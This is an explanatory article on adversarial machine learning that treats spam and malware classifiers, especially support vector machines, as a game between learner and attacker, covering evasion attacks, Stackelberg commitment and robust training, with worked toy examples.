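# Classifier security as a game between learner and attacker: support vector machines and the option to reject

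## The classifier, the attacker and the terms of the game

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, banks use them to pick out fraudulent card payments, and antivirus companies use them to flag malicious files. In each case, some of the inputs come from people who want them misclassified. Adversarial classification is the study of this situation, and one approach is to treat the classifier's designer and the attackers as two players in a game, in the mathematical sense. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the wider field, Biggio and Roli trace its origin to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published the first game of this kind.

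Spam is the standard example. Suppose a provider trains a filter on last year's mail, and the filter learns to treat the word "cheap" as a sign of spam. Senders notice that their mail no longer arrives and write "che4p" instead, an example from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). The provider retrains on the new messages, the filter learns to treat "che4p" as a sign of spam too, and the senders try something else. In the mid-2000s, senders moved their text into images. Providers responded with software that reads text inside images and with signatures of known spam images, and senders then added random noise to the images so that neither worked.

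Most learning methods assume that the training data and the data the classifier will meet in use come from one probability distribution (the stationarity assumption), and this contest breaks that assumption. Testing a filter on mail held back from the training set also relies on it, because the test estimates the error rate on last year's kind of mail. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, write p for the distribution at training time and ṗ for the one at the time of use, and they let the senders turn p into ṗ at a cost. Ordinary drift, such as a change of season or fashion, also makes p and ṗ differ, but ṗ depends on the filter only in the adversarial case. For example, the senders would have misspelled a different word if the provider had put its weight on that one instead.

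### The support vector machine

To compute anything, the provider has to turn each message into a list of numbers x, the features. Take a toy filter with two of them: x₁ counts how often "cheap" occurs and x₂ counts how often "meeting" occurs. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds a constant,

f(x) = w·x + b,

and it labels the message spam (+1) if f(x) is zero or more and legitimate (−1) otherwise. With w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1, a spam message that contains "cheap" twice and "meeting" once scores 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter catches it. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary: a line when there are two features, a hyperplane when there are more.

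Many boundaries may separate the same training examples. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest example on either side, and that distance is the margin. A point x lies at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so the SVM fixes the scale by requiring f(x) ≥ 1 on spam and f(x) ≤ −1 on legitimate mail. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin. In the toy filter, ‖w‖ is about 1.12 and the margin is about 0.89.

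Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the SVM tolerates violations and charges for them. The charge is the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),

where y is the true label, +1 or −1. For the spam message above, y·f(x) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.5: the label is right, but the point sits too close to the boundary. One more "cheap" would lift the score to 1.5 and bring the loss to zero. Now let the sender misspell both occurrences of "cheap". The count x₁ falls to 0, the score falls to −1.5, and the filter delivers the message. Since the true label is still +1, the loss is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

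Training an SVM means choosing w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and the constant C sets how much a violation costs relative to a narrow margin. One might prefer to minimise the plain number of errors, but Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, notes that this problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error count and it is convex, so a solver that finds a local minimum of the SVM objective has found the global one. Nothing in the objective refers to what a sender might do after deployment. The misspelled message, with its loss of 2.5, enters the sum only if the provider happens to have collected and labelled it.

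A straight boundary is sometimes too crude, and the usual remedy is a kernel. The SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, and only examples that lie on the margin or violate it have non-zero coefficients. Training and prediction therefore use the data only through inner products xᵢ·x. A kernel κ(xᵢ, x) replaces that product with the inner product of φ(xᵢ) and φ(x), where φ maps each input into a richer feature space, without computing φ explicitly. With two features, κ(x, z) = (x·z)² has the same effect as replacing x by (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). A flat boundary in those three coordinates is a curve in the original two. Kernels complicate any model of the attacker, because the sender writes the message x and controls φ(x) only through it. A model that lets the attacker move freely in the richer space may therefore include moves that no email could produce.

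### Evasion and poisoning

Writing "che4p" is an example of evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to the trained classifier but not the classifier itself. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the learner produce a worse classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses both terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. SVMs are also vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, shows how an attacker can compute training points that raise an SVM's test error.

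Evasion and poisoning can overlap when a provider retrains on whatever arrives, because a message written to evade the classifier one week becomes a training example the next. They still pose different problems for the learner, which can trust its training data under evasion, where the attack comes after training, but not under poisoning. Evasion is the subject from here on.

### Players, moves and payoffs

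The game has two players. The learner chooses the classifier, and the attacker changes inputs so that the classifier errs in the attacker's favour. "The attacker" is a simplification, since Brückner and his co-authors treat all senders, honest and abusive, as one player.

A strategy is what a player chooses. The learner's strategy might be the pair w and b, and the attacker's might be a rule for rewriting messages. Each pair of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number the player wants to maximise (many papers use costs instead and minimise them). A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other player's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

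In the following game, the sender can disguise the spam or write it plainly. The provider can just filter the mail, or can also run a desk that reports the senders of disguised mail to their hosting companies. Each cell lists the provider's payoff first and the sender's second.

| | Sender disguises | Sender writes plainly |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider only filters** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Provider filters and reports** | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

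Plain spam is easy to block, so the provider does well in the right-hand column. The reporting desk lowers the provider's payoff by one point whatever the sender does, and a reported sender loses an account. The payoffs follow an example used in both *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), except that here the sender gets one point less throughout the second row. This change fits the spam scenario and doesn't change any best response.

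When both sides choose at the same time, the provider only filters, because filtering alone earns it one point more than reporting, whatever the sender does. The sender can work this out, so it disguises the mail. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each side 1 point.

Now suppose the provider moves first and publicly signs a contract for the reporting desk that it cannot cancel. The sender sees this and chooses plain mail, which gives it 0, over disguised mail, which would give it −1. The provider gets 2, twice as much as before, by committing to a move that would have been a mistake in the simultaneous game. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it and responds. The commitment must be binding, because if the provider only announced a reporting desk, it could gain a point by closing it, and a sender who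 expected that would keep disguising its mail.

The provider can do better still by using a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities, instead of a pure strategy, which is a single fixed move. Suppose the provider commits to running the desk on a randomly chosen 51% of days. Disguised mail then earns the sender 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 on average, slightly less than the 0 from plain mail, so the sender still writes plainly. The provider earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Lowering the probability towards one half brings this arbitrarily close to 2.5. At exactly one half the sender is indifferent, and the follower is usually assumed to do what the leader prefers in that case, because otherwise no best mixture would exist. The sender may know the probabilities but must not know which days have been drawn. As Conitzer points out, a follower who sees the outcome of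 the draw is facing a pure strategy, and then the leader can get no more than 2.

With the same four cells, the provider gets 1, 2 or nearly 2.5, depending on the order of moves and what the other side can see. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that moving first never hurts a leader who can randomise, because the leader could commit to the Nash strategy and, with ties broken in the leader's favour, do at least as well as in the equilibrium. They also note that an attacker who moves second needs to see the leader's strategy but doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs. In the simultaneous game, the sender had to know the provider's payoffs to predict that the provider would only filter.

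Their own subject is physical security, such as police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, where the police commit to a random schedule and an attacker may watch before acting. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, identifies this order of play, defender first and attacker second, as the part of those models that carries over to machine learning. This order fits spam filtering well but imperfectly. Deploying a filter is a kind of commitment, and senders can study which of their messages arrive. But Brückner and colleagues observe that providers do not publish full documentation of their defences, so it is pessimistic to assume that the attacker knows everything about them. They consider repeated simultaneous play the better model when the learner can keep adding the attacker's latest moves to the training data. Brückner also considers a third order, in which the learner moves last and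 already has the unlabelled messages when building the filter. The problem is then less a game than a matter of correcting for a known shift in the data.

In one class of games the order matters much less. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Imagine a filter that can block only one of two words, and a sender who must use one of them. The provider wins a point from the sender if the words match and loses a point if they differ. Whoever commits openly to a pure strategy loses, and no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If either player chooses each word with probability one half, the expected payoff is 0 whatever the other does, and it makes no difference who went first. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem at work. When players can mix, the most that the learner can guarantee while moving first equals the least to which the attacker can hold the learner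 while moving first:

max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ),

where u is the learner's payoff, σ the learner's mixed strategy and τ the attacker's. The theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies, and in those games Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide.

Spammers and fraudsters are after money, so their goals conflict with the learner's without being exact opposites. Brückner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, facing a provider who wants to catch spam while almost never blocking a legitimate message. Much of the early work nevertheless treated every contest over a classifier as zero-sum, meaning that the attacker does whatever hurts the learner most. A learner who plans for such an attacker may give up accuracy to guard against attacks that nobody would profit from.

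### A third answer

So far the filter has had to assign one of two labels. A reject option adds a third output, which is to abstain at a specified penalty. The penalty might reflect the wage of a person who reads the message and the delay while it waits. The inputs on which the classifier abstains make up the reject region. A simple reject region is a band around the decision boundary. Chow's rule, the classical result for inputs that nobody has manipulated, sets the band's width by weighing the penalty for abstaining against the penalty for an error.

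Suppose the toy filter sends a message to a human reader whenever f(x) lies strictly between −1 and 1. The original spam message, with a score of 0.5, now goes to the reader. Without the reject option, the sender needed to misspell only one "cheap" to get through, since that lowers the score to −0.5. With the option, the altered message also goes to the reader. So does a legitimate email that contains "cheap" once and "meeting" once, because its two features have the same values as those of the altered spam. The provider pays for both checks. If the sender misspells both instances of "cheap", however, the score falls to −1.5 and the message reaches the inbox unchecked.

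## What the attacker can change, know and afford

The example of the sender who got past the toy filter by misspelling "cheap" twice assumed that the sender knew which word to misspell, could misspell it without losing the customer, and gained enough from the delivery to bother. A model of the attacker has to state which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and how the loss from making a change compares with the gain from getting through.

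What the attacker can change depends on the application. A spammer can add almost any word to a message. Someone who hides malicious code in a PDF file can easily insert new objects but, as Biggio and colleagues point out, can hardly remove one without corrupting the file. The attacker may know nothing about the classifier, its exact weights, or something in between. Analysts usually assume the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm, because a defence that depends on keeping those secret can fail once they leak. Changes hurt the attacker mostly by making the attack less effective. A heavily rewritten advertisement sells less, and a bloated PDF infects fewer machines because it takes longer to transmit.

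### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge. The attacker changes only malicious inputs. It loses points for each feature it changes and gains points when a malicious input is classified as innocent. The learner gains points for each correct label and loses points for each wrong one.

The learner starts with a naive Bayes filter, the standard spam filter of the time. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words as independent within each class, so that the probability of a whole message is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

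log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)],

where + stands for spam and − for legitimate mail. The filter labels a message spam if this sum, the log odds, exceeds a threshold that depends on how costly each kind of error is. The excess over the threshold is the gap, and the attacker has to remove at least that much.

Suppose the classifier again uses two words, but records only whether each is present. "Cheap" occurs in 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. If both kinds of mail are equally common and both kinds of error equally serious, the threshold is zero. A message with "cheap" and without "meeting" has probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 among spam and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 among legitimate mail. The ratio is 11.4 and its logarithm, the gap, is 2.43. Adding "meeting" lowers the log odds by 2.94, and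 removing "cheap" lowers them by 2.60, so either change gets the message through. If adding a word reduces the sender's payoff by 1 and removing "cheap", the selling point, reduces it by 3, the sender adds "meeting", provided that getting through is worth more than 1.

With thousands of words, the attacker has to solve an integer program:

minimise Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) subject to Σᵢ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap(x).

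Here Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ, and LO is the feature's contribution to the log odds. The problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem (choosing items by weight and value). Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution to any chosen precision by rounding the log odds to whole steps and building up the solution feature by feature. The attacker sends the disguised message if the disguise costs less than the gain from getting through, and otherwise sends the original.

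### The learner's corrected prediction

The learner in this model knows the attacker's prices and rewards, and can therefore work out what would have become of every spam message. Legitimate mail stays as it was, so only the probability of a message given that it is spam needs correcting:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x that the attacker would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the attacker would have left it alone.

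In the two-word example, a message that contains both words originally had probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 among spam and 0.05 among legitimate mail, so naive Bayes delivers it. The correction adds 0.57 to the spam figure to account for messages that acquired "meeting" as a disguise. The probabilities are then 0.60 among spam and 0.05 among legitimate mail, or odds of 12 to 1, so the corrected filter blocks the message. With a realistic vocabulary, there are too many possible originals to search through them all. Dalvi and colleagues therefore derived bounds on the sum and found that a lower bound, which counts only certain originals one feature away from x′, worked well in practice.

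The correction also changes the label of the message that contains only "cheap". The modelled attacker never sends this message, so its probability among spam drops from 0.57 to 0, and the corrected filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues count this as a benefit because some legitimate messages that naive Bayes blocked now arrive. But in the two-word example, a spammer who doesn't disguise the message also reaches the inbox.

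The main test used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 points for each delivered message. It lost 1 point per added word in one scenario, 0.1 points per added character in another, and 1 point per word replaced with a synonym in the third. The learner lost 1 point for each missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked legitimate one. On unaltered mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages with the 10-point penalty and 165 with the 1,000-point penalty. The table gives the number missed, out of 481, after the spammer altered its messages.

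| Spammer's tactic | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Corrected filter, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1,000 | Corrected filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds words, priced per word | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Adds words, priced per character | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Substitutes synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

The corrected filter blocked only one legitimate message across all these runs. When the spammer could only add words, the filter did about as well as naive Bayes had done on unaltered mail. However, the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the learner assumed, including the penalty for each change, so these results apply to the case where the learner's model of the attacker is correct.

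### One move each

The corrected filter and the disguised spam are not a Nash equilibrium. In the two-word example, the sender's best response to the corrected filter is to go back to the plain message, which requires no changes and now gets through. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that they compute only one move by each side and that their attacker assumes the filter's designer hasn't noticed the attack. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the result as the first two steps of best-response dynamics, in which the players take turns responding to each other's last move.

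The 2004 paper states one equilibrium result but omits the proof. If every change either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. Finding it requires the exact probability of every input, which neither side has. The paper leaves open whether an equilibrium exists for other costs, and the size of the game makes computing one unattractive. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A classifier may label each message either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, or 2¹⁰²⁴ with just ten words as features. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium would be very useful, because equilibrium strategies assume that the opponent plays optimally.

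They did let the game continue over repeated rounds in the scenario with added words. In each round, the simulated spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter from its outputs and then attacked the copy. The corrected filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the learner's payoff kept alternating between two values because the spammer kept changing which words it added. When words typical of legitimate mail became common in spam, the next filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

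### An attacker who has to ask

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers seldom know the classifier. Their attacker knows the features and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The attacker must learn everything else through queries, by submitting messages and observing their labels. A spammer can do this by opening an account with the provider and sending mail to it.

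The aim is to find the cheapest message that gets through, with costs given by a linear function,

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

The message xᵃ is the one the sender would most like to send, and aᵢ > 0 is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features are yes/no indicators for words, the cost is the number of changed words. Because the function includes no reward for success, the model can be used to find the attacker's best disguise but not to decide whether it is worth sending.

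For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε > 0, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the delivered message. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature to find a message almost on the decision boundary. Moving each other feature from there until the label flips again reveals its weight relative to the first.

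An attacker who knows the weights needs to change only one feature, the one with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because any other feature would cost more to change for the same drop in score. In the toy filter from before, "cheap" has weight 1 and "meeting" has weight −0.5. If removing one "cheap" costs 3 and adding one "meeting" costs 1, the ratios are 1/3 and 1/2. Lowering the original spam's score from 0.5 to the boundary then costs 1 by adding one "meeting", compared with 1.5 by removing half a "cheap" if counts could be fractional.

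When a feature can only be present or absent, changing a single word may not be enough to change the label. Even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But Lowd and Meek prove that, if all changes count equally, polynomially many queries suffice to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a delivered message and lists its differences from xᵃ. The attacker then undoes every unnecessary difference, swaps any two differences for a single new one where the message still gets through, and stops when neither step works. If another message could get through with fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would have to outweigh the two least useful changes in the current message, so the attacker would have found that swap.

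They tested this on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and the attacker could manipulate the 23,000 that were dictionary words. The median disguise changed 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. An attacker restricted to the 1,000 most common words needed only about 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but had to change a few more words. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first feature to work from, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

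Keeping the weights secret therefore forced the attacker to send queries but didn't prevent the attack. Still, a hundred thousand test messages is a lot to send, and the proofs assume that the filter stays fixed while the attacker experiments. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse, and that knowledge of the domain can reduce the number of queries considerably. They leave open whether what an attacker learns one day would help against a filter retrained the next. A filter that can abstain also gives the attacker a third possible output to learn from.

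### Minimising the decision value of an SVM

Lowd and Meek's attacker has no reason to go further than the point where the label flips. Biggio and colleagues argue that a provider could stop such an attacker by making the threshold slightly stricter. Theirs tries to look as innocent as a fixed budget allows:

minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here x⁰ is the original malicious input, d measures the distance between inputs, d_max is the perturbation budget, and ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the SVM's decision value f(x). With a budget of two changes, this attacker misspells both instances of "cheap" in the toy example, although misspelling one would be enough to cross the boundary. Some researchers train SVMs against attacks limited in other ways, such as free-range and restrained attacks.

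If the attacker knows the classifier, ĝ is the true decision value. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the trained SVM. This attacker collects some inputs, queries the target for their labels, trains a surrogate SVM on them and attacks the surrogate. If the target doesn't answer queries, the attacker can use the true labels.

Biggio and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent. At each step the attacker moves the input in the direction that lowers ĝ fastest, and pulls it back if it leaves the permitted set. For a linear SVM this direction is the same everywhere, so the attacker changes the feature with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then moves to the next. For an SVM with a kernel, the direction depends on the current input, and the descent can end in a flat region of ĝ far from any real data, with the input still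 classified as malicious. To counter this, Biggio and colleagues add a term, weighted by a constant λ, that draws the attack towards known legitimate inputs.

The attack was tested on SVMs that detected malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM when its false alarm rate was held at 0.5%. An attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

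SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares inputs by their distance, resisted longer. The attraction towards legitimate files helped a fully informed attacker against one of these SVMs, but it slowed the attack on the linear SVM by making the route less direct.

Some of the RBF kernel's apparent robustness may come from the limitations of the attack used to test it. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two RBF SVMs on a toy dataset, changing only γ, the parameter that sets how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. Both classified the test data perfectly. With γ = 100, gradient descent moved two sample points across the boundary. With γ = 10,000, the decision function was almost flat between the classes, and the same points either moved away from the boundary or took many more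 steps to reach it. On handwritten digits and on spam, a small decrease in γ abruptly increased the attack's success rate.

Han and Rubinstein recommend a well-chosen γ as a defence against gradient descent. But a flat decision function stops only an attacker who follows the gradient, and another search method may still evade the classifier. Gradient descent is not always the attacker's best response, so a test that assumes it is can overestimate the classifier's security. Li and Vorobeychik raise the same concern about training against any heuristic attack. Their heuristic changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, and they restart it from many random points to make missing an attack less likely.

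They also bring the various ways of weighing cost against success into one framework. In one version, the attacker looks for the lowest-cost input that passes the filter, and sends the original if that cost exceeds a budget. In the other, the attacker minimises the decision value plus the cost of the changes, and so keeps making the input look more innocent as long as this lowers the decision value by more than it raises the cost. Both versions assume that each malicious training example is what its author would send if there were no filter. This assumption is doubtful for a provider whose training spam already contains disguised words such as "che4p".

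### Substituting similar features

A linear cost function adds up a separate cost for each feature changed. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* pointed out that this can greatly overstate the cost of an attack, because one feature can often substitute for another. A spammer can write "cash" for "money" or "claerance" for "clearance" and lose little. If each change has a cost of 1, Lowd and Meek's function gives the first substitution a cost of 2, because it counts removing "money" and adding "cash" as separate changes.

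Li and Vorobeychik assign to each feature i a class Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes and replace the cost function with

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min over j of aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢᴬ|,

where xᴬ is the attacker's preferred input and j runs over those members of Fᵢ whose value has changed. If "money" goes and "cash" comes in, the new value for "cash" matches the old value for "money", the difference is zero, and the swap is free. In simulated attacks with letter substitutions on the Enron email collection, the attacker's costs fell well below those under the linear function, and they fell further as the classes grew. A sender with a fixed budget can therefore afford to evade the filter far more often.

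This creates a problem for the common machine learning practice of dropping features that add little accuracy, which is meant to keep the classifier from fitting accidents of the training data. Suppose the toy filter's provider leaves out a third word, "bargain", which would get a weight of 0.8, because it was rare in last year's spam. The sender replaces both instances of "cheap" with "bargain", the score falls from 0.5 to −1.5, and the filter delivers the message. If the provider had kept the word, the score would have been 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, and the filter would have blocked the message.

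To measure the effect, Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, neural networks and SVMs with linear and RBF kernels on two email collections and a set of web advertisements. They ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes and kept only the top ones, from 5 to as many as 1,000. The lowest error tended to require more features when an attacker responded to the classifier than when none did. This held even under the linear cost function. Substitution could make the rise in error steeper.

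One remedy is to merge each class of substitutes into a single feature, so that swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the classifier's input. This worked well on the Enron mail but rather poorly on Ling-Spam.

Han and Rubinstein note that other researchers recommend smaller feature sets as a defence, which contradicts the advice to keep more. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Li and Vorobeychik chose features by frequency alone. A method that also considers how easily an attacker can exploit each choice could discard features without leaving the attacker a ready substitute.

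## Training a support vector machine against the worst permitted change

Keeping extra features helps only if the classifier puts suitable weights on them, and an ordinary SVM chooses its weights from last year's messages exactly as they arrived. A learner who expects evasion can change what the SVM minimises. For each training example, the new objective uses the largest hinge loss that an attacker could cause within a budget:

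minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max over permitted δᵢ of max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)).

Here δᵢ is the change to example i, and the inner maximum is that example's worst-case hinge loss. The game is zero-sum because the attacker maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises. It therefore excludes attackers who have a goal other than raising the learner's loss. The learner moves first, because the attacker picks each δᵢ after seeing w and b.

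The hinge loss is never smaller than the error count, so the sum of the worst-case losses is an upper limit on how many training examples an attacker could get misclassified within the budget. To use this objective, the learner has to solve the attacker's problem for every example and every candidate w, which is easy for a linear classifier.

### Subtracting the attack from the margin

Suppose the attacker may make any change of size at most ε, measured by some norm: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Because f is linear,

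y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y(w·δ).

The attacker can only affect the last term, and the lowest value it can reach is −ε‖w‖\*. The quantity ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all changes of size 1, and mathematicians call it the dual norm. The worst-case hinge loss is then

max(0, 1 − [y·f(x) − ε‖w‖\*]).

The formula no longer contains the attack, only a deduction from the margin. The size of the deduction depends on how the budget measures a change. The toy filter with w = (1, −0.5) assigns a score of 0.5 to the spam message that contains "cheap" twice and "meeting" once. With ε = 1, the results for this message are as follows.

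| The budget limits | Dual norm of w | Lowest score | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | largest weight, 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| the Euclidean length (ℓ₂) | Euclidean length, 1.12 | −0.62 | 1.62 |
| each feature's change separately (ℓ∞) | sum of absolute weights, 1.5 | −1 | 2 |

Under the ℓ₁ budget the sender removes one "cheap". Under the ℓ∞ budget it removes one "cheap" and also adds one "meeting".

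If a linear boundary can separate the training data, the learner can require that no permitted attack bring any example inside the margin. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) states this problem for an ℓ∞ budget of size c. The learner minimises ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) − c‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example, where the worst attack moves each feature by c in the direction that lowers y(w·x). This constraint can tilt the boundary, because many moderate weights have a larger ℓ₁ norm than one large weight of the same Euclidean length.

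When the attacker has a Euclidean budget ε smaller than the margin, the ordinary hard-margin SVM is already the learner's best reply. The attack brings every example closer to the boundary by the same distance ε, so the boundary that was furthest from its nearest examples before the attack still is afterward.

### When robustness equals regularisation

The term ε‖w‖ resembles the penalty on large weights that the SVM objective already contains. Practitioners call such a penalty regularisation and use it to keep the classifier from fitting accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, worked out when the two are the same thing. For every w and b,

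max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = c‖w‖\* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

provided that no linear boundary separates the training data. The attacker has a single budget c for the whole training set and may divide it among the examples in any way.

The proof first shows that a change of size ‖δᵢ‖ raises an example's hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖\*, so all the changes together add at most c‖w‖\*. It then shows that the attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget c on one misclassified example, whose loss already grows linearly. If the data are not separable, every boundary misclassifies at least one example.

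The penalty in this result is c‖w‖, while the standard SVM uses ½‖w‖². Xu and his co-authors note that the two problems are equivalent up to a change in the constant that weighs the penalty against the losses. An ordinary SVM with a given C is therefore also a robust classifier for some total budget c, although nobody chose that budget with an attacker in mind.

Giving each example its own attack budget changes the result. Suppose the toy filter meets three spam messages that score −0.5, 0.5 and 3. Their hinge losses are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 2. An attacker with a shared Euclidean budget of 1 can raise the sum by 1.12, to 3.12. If each message has its own budget of 1, the losses become 2.62, 1.62 and 0, which sum to 4.24. The third loss stays at 0 because that message still scores 1.88 after the attack. The total increase is twice ‖w‖, but with other weights the attack might raise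 the loss of one message or all three, so adding a fixed multiple of ‖w‖ to the ordinary loss cannot replace calculating the worst-case loss.

Spam fits the second case better, since each sender rewrites its own message whatever the others do. The theorem also allows changes to legitimate mail, which a spammer cannot make. Xu and colleagues were concerned with noise as well as attackers, and they consider separate budgets too pessimistic for noise. To cover every disturbance that a shared budget c allows, separate budgets must give each of the m examples the full c, so the total disturbance can reach mc.

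The separability condition matters too, because if every example lies far enough outside the margin, a small attack causes no loss. Since c‖w‖\* is still positive, the regularised objective then overstates the damage. This always happens with some kernels, including the Gaussian one, because they can separate any set of distinct training points, so for them the penalty is guaranteed only to be an upper bound.

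### Deleting words

A norm describes a spammer's changes only crudely. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead let the attacker delete up to K features of each example by setting them to zero, as when a sender drops a word. The attacker deletes the K features with the largest contributions to the correct decision, y·wⱼxⱼ, and the margin shrinks by their sum. With K = 1, the sender in the toy example deletes "cheap", which contributes 2 points, and the score falls from 0.5 to −1.5. Training against these deletions spreads the weight over several words, so that no single deletion reduces the margin much.

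Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier on two spam collections, training on 50 messages at a time and deleting words at random from the test messages. On Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, it made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even before any deletion. On mail from one author's inbox, it did better until about 20 words were deleted, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. Random deletion is milder than the worst-case deletion used in training. They chose K using held-out messages with the same number of random deletions as the test set, which helped the robust classifier because an email provider would not know that number beforehand.

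### Free-range and restrained attacks

*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) defines two limits on how far an attacker can change an input, assuming that only malicious inputs can be changed. Both limits depend on the input's original values. An ℓ∞ budget of 1, which lets each feature change by up to 1, would allow an attacker to reduce a word count from 0 to −1. Bounds based on each feature's actual range prevent this.

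In the free-range attack, the attacker knows the lowest and highest value of every feature and can move each one part of the way to either end:

C_f (xⱼᵐⁱⁿ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f (xⱼᵐᵃˣ − xⱼ).

The constant C_f lies between 0 (no attack) and 1 (the attacker can reach any point in the range). This attacker does not consider whether an altered input still works. At C_f = 1, the attacker can turn any malicious input into the one the classifier scores as most innocent, and a linear classifier can block the attack only by blocking every input.

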